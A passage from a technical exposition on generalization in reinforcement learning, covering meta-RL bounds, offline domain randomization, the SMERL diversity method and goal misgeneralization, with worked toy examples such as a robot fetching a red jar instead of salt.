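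- $I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)$ is how much the policy that the inner loop produces for one MDP reveals about that MDP.

The divergence splits further into parts for the starting states, the transitions and the rewards. This could help an engineer who knows that only the floor has changed, because the parts for the starting states and the rewards are then zero.

The bound's numerical value is rarely informative. The drop can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is useful only if the expression in brackets is below 1. A divergence of 0.5 nats is enough to bring that expression to 1 (a nat is a unit of information, and finding out which of two equally likely things is true takes 0.69 nats). If a policy trains only in A and then faces A and B equally often, the divergence is 0.69 nats. The transition and reward terms are also multiplied by the number of steps, so in an episode of 1,000 steps,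 changing the chance of slipping from 50% to 52% is enough to make the bound useless.

The divergence is also infinite if training includes an environment that the target distribution doesn't. In the running example, training an adaptive policy in A and B and deploying it only in A does no harm, but the bound is still infinite.

Liu interprets the third term as a bias that remains even with unlimited training environments and no shift, but the running example suggests otherwise. A policy that tries Left and switches if it fails reveals whether it is in A or B, so the third term is $\sqrt{2\times0.69}\approx1.18$, more than the largest possible drop. Yet if A and B are equally likely in training and deployment, and the rule is fixed in advance, the expected drop is zero. The inner loop is the same procedure in training and deployment, so without shift only what $\theta$ retains about the particular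 training MDPs can cause a drop. Applying the same proof method to $\theta$ alone gives a bound without the third term.

A separate bound covers training on a broad family and deploying in a narrow part of it, and it avoids the infinite divergence. Liu concludes from this bound that adding unrelated training tasks may not help and can even make the bound worse. The formula supports the first claim more strongly than the second, because unrelated tasks add nothing directly to its sum and can make the bound worse only by changing how the learner adapts to related tasks.

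The paper has no experiments. A policy can have a small drop and still earn a poor return. For example, a policy that always plays Safe has no drop between A and B, however their probabilities change, but earns only 6 over ten steps.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

If an engineer has recordings from the real environment, the training distribution need not be a guess. The method that Fickinger and colleagues study, called offline domain randomization, fits it to those recordings. If $\xi$ stands for the simulator's physical parameters, the fitted distribution $p_\phi$ is the one that maximises

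$$\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\log\,\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

In their analysis, $p_\phi$ is a normal distribution. As it converges to the real parameters, its spread shrinks to zero, so any small region around them eventually contains more than half of the probability. A uniform distribution over many parameters can give such a region almost no probability, which weakens Chen and colleagues' bound.

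When several distributions explain the recorded situations equally well, the estimate converges to the set of those distributions, but the theorem doesn't determine which one the method will pick. If the real environment is outside the simulator's family, the estimate approaches the distribution within that family that best explains the data. Both results assume unlimited data, so they can't be used to work out how many hours of recordings are enough.

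The formula takes the expectation inside the logarithm for each transition, so the method scores every recorded transition as if the parameters had been redrawn just before it. Suppose the only parameter is the probability that the floor slips on a given step, and the recordings contain slips on half of the steps. A floor that slips at random half the time then fits the data exactly as well as an equal mixture of floors that always slip and floors that never do. This tie matters for adaptation, because a robot facing the mixture could identify its floor after one step, while a robot on the randomly slipping floor has nothing to learn. Fickinger and colleagues exclude such ties by assumption. Scoring each recording as a whole would separate the two cases, because under the mixture each recording would contain either only slips or none.

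With little data, a maximum-likelihood fit can also be too confident. If the robot has taken three steps and slipped on all of them, the best-fitting slip probability is 1. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the slip probability would expect a slip on the next step with probability 0.8 and would still consider a wide range of values plausible. A policy that has to work in a real environment should train on that range, for the same reason that the zookeeper should take its misreadings into account.

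### Broad and narrow distributions

A broader training distribution is more likely to include the real environment, but it can lower the policy's return there. The size of the reduction depends on how quickly the policy can identify its environment. Over ten steps in the running example, a policy trained only in A earns 10 in A and 0 in B. Adding B to the training distribution produces a policy that earns 10 in one and 9 in the other, so the return falls by at most one point. In the earlier version with 100 environments, ten steps are far too few to find the right action, so the best policy plays Safe and earns 6.

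A broad training distribution therefore does a lot of harm only when its environments are hard to tell apart. An engineer who can't collect more data can still widen the ranges of parameters that the robot will identify within seconds, such as motor strength, and use the available measurements for parameters the robot can't safely test.

Narrowing the distribution carries a risk that the training score does not measure. Once the spread of a fitted distribution reaches zero, the policy trains in only one environment and gains no return by learning to adapt. It is then unprepared if the fit is slightly wrong or if the environment later changes, for example because the floor is polished. Fitting the centre to data while keeping some spread protects against this, but lowers return somewhat if the fit was right.

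### Several solutions to a single MDP

Sometimes an engineer has one simulator instead of a family of environments to train on, and doesn't know what will change. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes learning several different ways to solve the one available MDP. If a change blocks one solution, another may still work, just as a hiker who remembers several paths through a forest can take a longer one when a tree falls across the shortest.

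Their method, SMERL, trains one network that takes a number $z$ as an extra input and behaves differently for each value:

1. Train an ordinary policy to estimate the best possible return.
2. At the start of each episode, draw $z$ at random and keep it until the episode ends.
3. Train a second network, the discriminator, to guess $z$ from the states the agent visits.
4. If the episode's return was close to the best, add a bonus of $\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$ to the reward in each state, where $q$ is the discriminator's probability for the true $z$ and $p$ is the probability of drawing it.
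5. In a new environment, try each value of $z$ for one episode and keep the one with the highest return.

With five values of $z$, the bonus is about 1.6 when the discriminator gives the correct value probability 1, and 0 when it gives all five values equal probability. The policies therefore learn to go to different places, but only once they are good at the task.

In theory, this works in a new environment if the best policy there is also nearly optimal in the training environment and produces the same behaviour in both. A forest where a fallen tree blocks the shorter path meets both conditions, because the other path is only slightly longer and the tree doesn't change it. A forest in which every path is icy doesn't, because walking has different results everywhere.

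The theory also requires enough values of $z$ to cover all the nearly optimal policies, but the main experiments used only five policies. There can be far more nearly optimal policies than that. For example, a ten-by-ten grid has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners.

These experiments used three simulated robots and added an obstacle, a push on one joint or a temporary motor failure. SMERL matched or outperformed SAC, a standard algorithm, whether SAC had one policy or five. It also matched or outperformed a method that always adds the diversity bonus, with some exceptions on one robot. Each result averages only three training runs, and all the methods failed most of the tests when the change was large.

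The returns of the five policies on the half-cheetah under a push show when it matters to be able to choose among policies. Policy 5 performed best in training.

| Strength of the push | Best policy | Its return | Return of policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | 5 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | 1 | −223 | −424 |
| 500 | 3 | −284 | −670 |
| 700 | 3 | −770 | −914 |
| 900 | 2 | −1238 | −1283 |

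Switching policies helps most when pushes are of intermediate strength, because the usual policy already withstands weak pushes and none of the policies withstands strong ones. The scores are noisy, since policy 3 did better at a strength of 500 than at 300.

SMERL's rule for choosing a policy is a simple form of learning during deployment. The choice depends on earlier episodes, although each of the five policies is memoryless. Kumar and colleagues don't count the five trial episodes in the score, so the method suits a robot that can withstand four falls before it finds a way of walking that works. SMERL can choose only among the five policies it learned in training. A meta-learned policy can adapt its behavior to what it has just observed, but training one requires a family of environments.

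### Goals that training can't tell apart

A policy can also fail in a new environment by competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Suppose the robot chef receives a reward of 1 for fetching the salt, and the salt is in a red jar in every training kitchen. Fetching the salt and fetching the red jar then earn the same reward during training. In a new kitchen where the salt is in a blue jar and the red one holds sugar, a robot that learned to fetch the red jar will navigate the unfamiliar room, open the right cupboard and bring back sugar.

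This is a failure of identification, like the one in the running example without feedback. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than the other. Both goals predict every training reward exactly, so their relative probability stays at its prior value, however many kitchens training includes. Varying the layout, lighting and floor friction makes no difference as long as the salt stays in a red jar. Which goal the network learns depends on which is easier for it to represent, and the jar's colour may well be easier than its contents.

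Learning several solutions doesn't help in this case either. SMERL rewards policies for visiting different states, but a policy that goes to salt and a policy that goes to red jars can visit exactly the same states.

If a few training kitchens separate the goals, minimizing the maximum regret can rule out the wrong one even when maximizing the average return does not. Suppose one kitchen in a thousand has its salt in a blue jar. A policy that always fetches the red jar has an average return of 0.999, and one that always fetches the salt has an average of 1, so training that stops within 1% of the best average could end with either. The maximum regret over the training kitchens is 1 for the red-jar policy and 0 for the salt policy. A policy within 0.01 of the smallest possible maximum regret must therefore fetch the salt at least 99% of the time in every training kitchen, however rare the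 blue jars are.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this argument formally. It proves that a policy can pursue the wrong goal while nearly maximising average return, but not while nearly achieving minimax regret. In its experiments on procedurally generated grid worlds, domain randomization produced policies that pursued the wrong goal. Methods that choose training environments by their estimated regret were more robust, although they didn't find the minimax-regret policy in every case. Such methods have to find the rare kitchens and recognise that the policy does badly in them, which is difficult when the regret estimate is poor.

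If the goals call for the same behavior in every kitchen in the family, no choice of objective helps. The designer then has to anticipate the confusion and build a kitchen where the goals call for different behavior. The robot could also discover the mistake during deployment, but only if it receives some sign that the sugar was wrong and has been trained to respond to such signs. A robot that was right in every training kitchen has had no practice responding to them.
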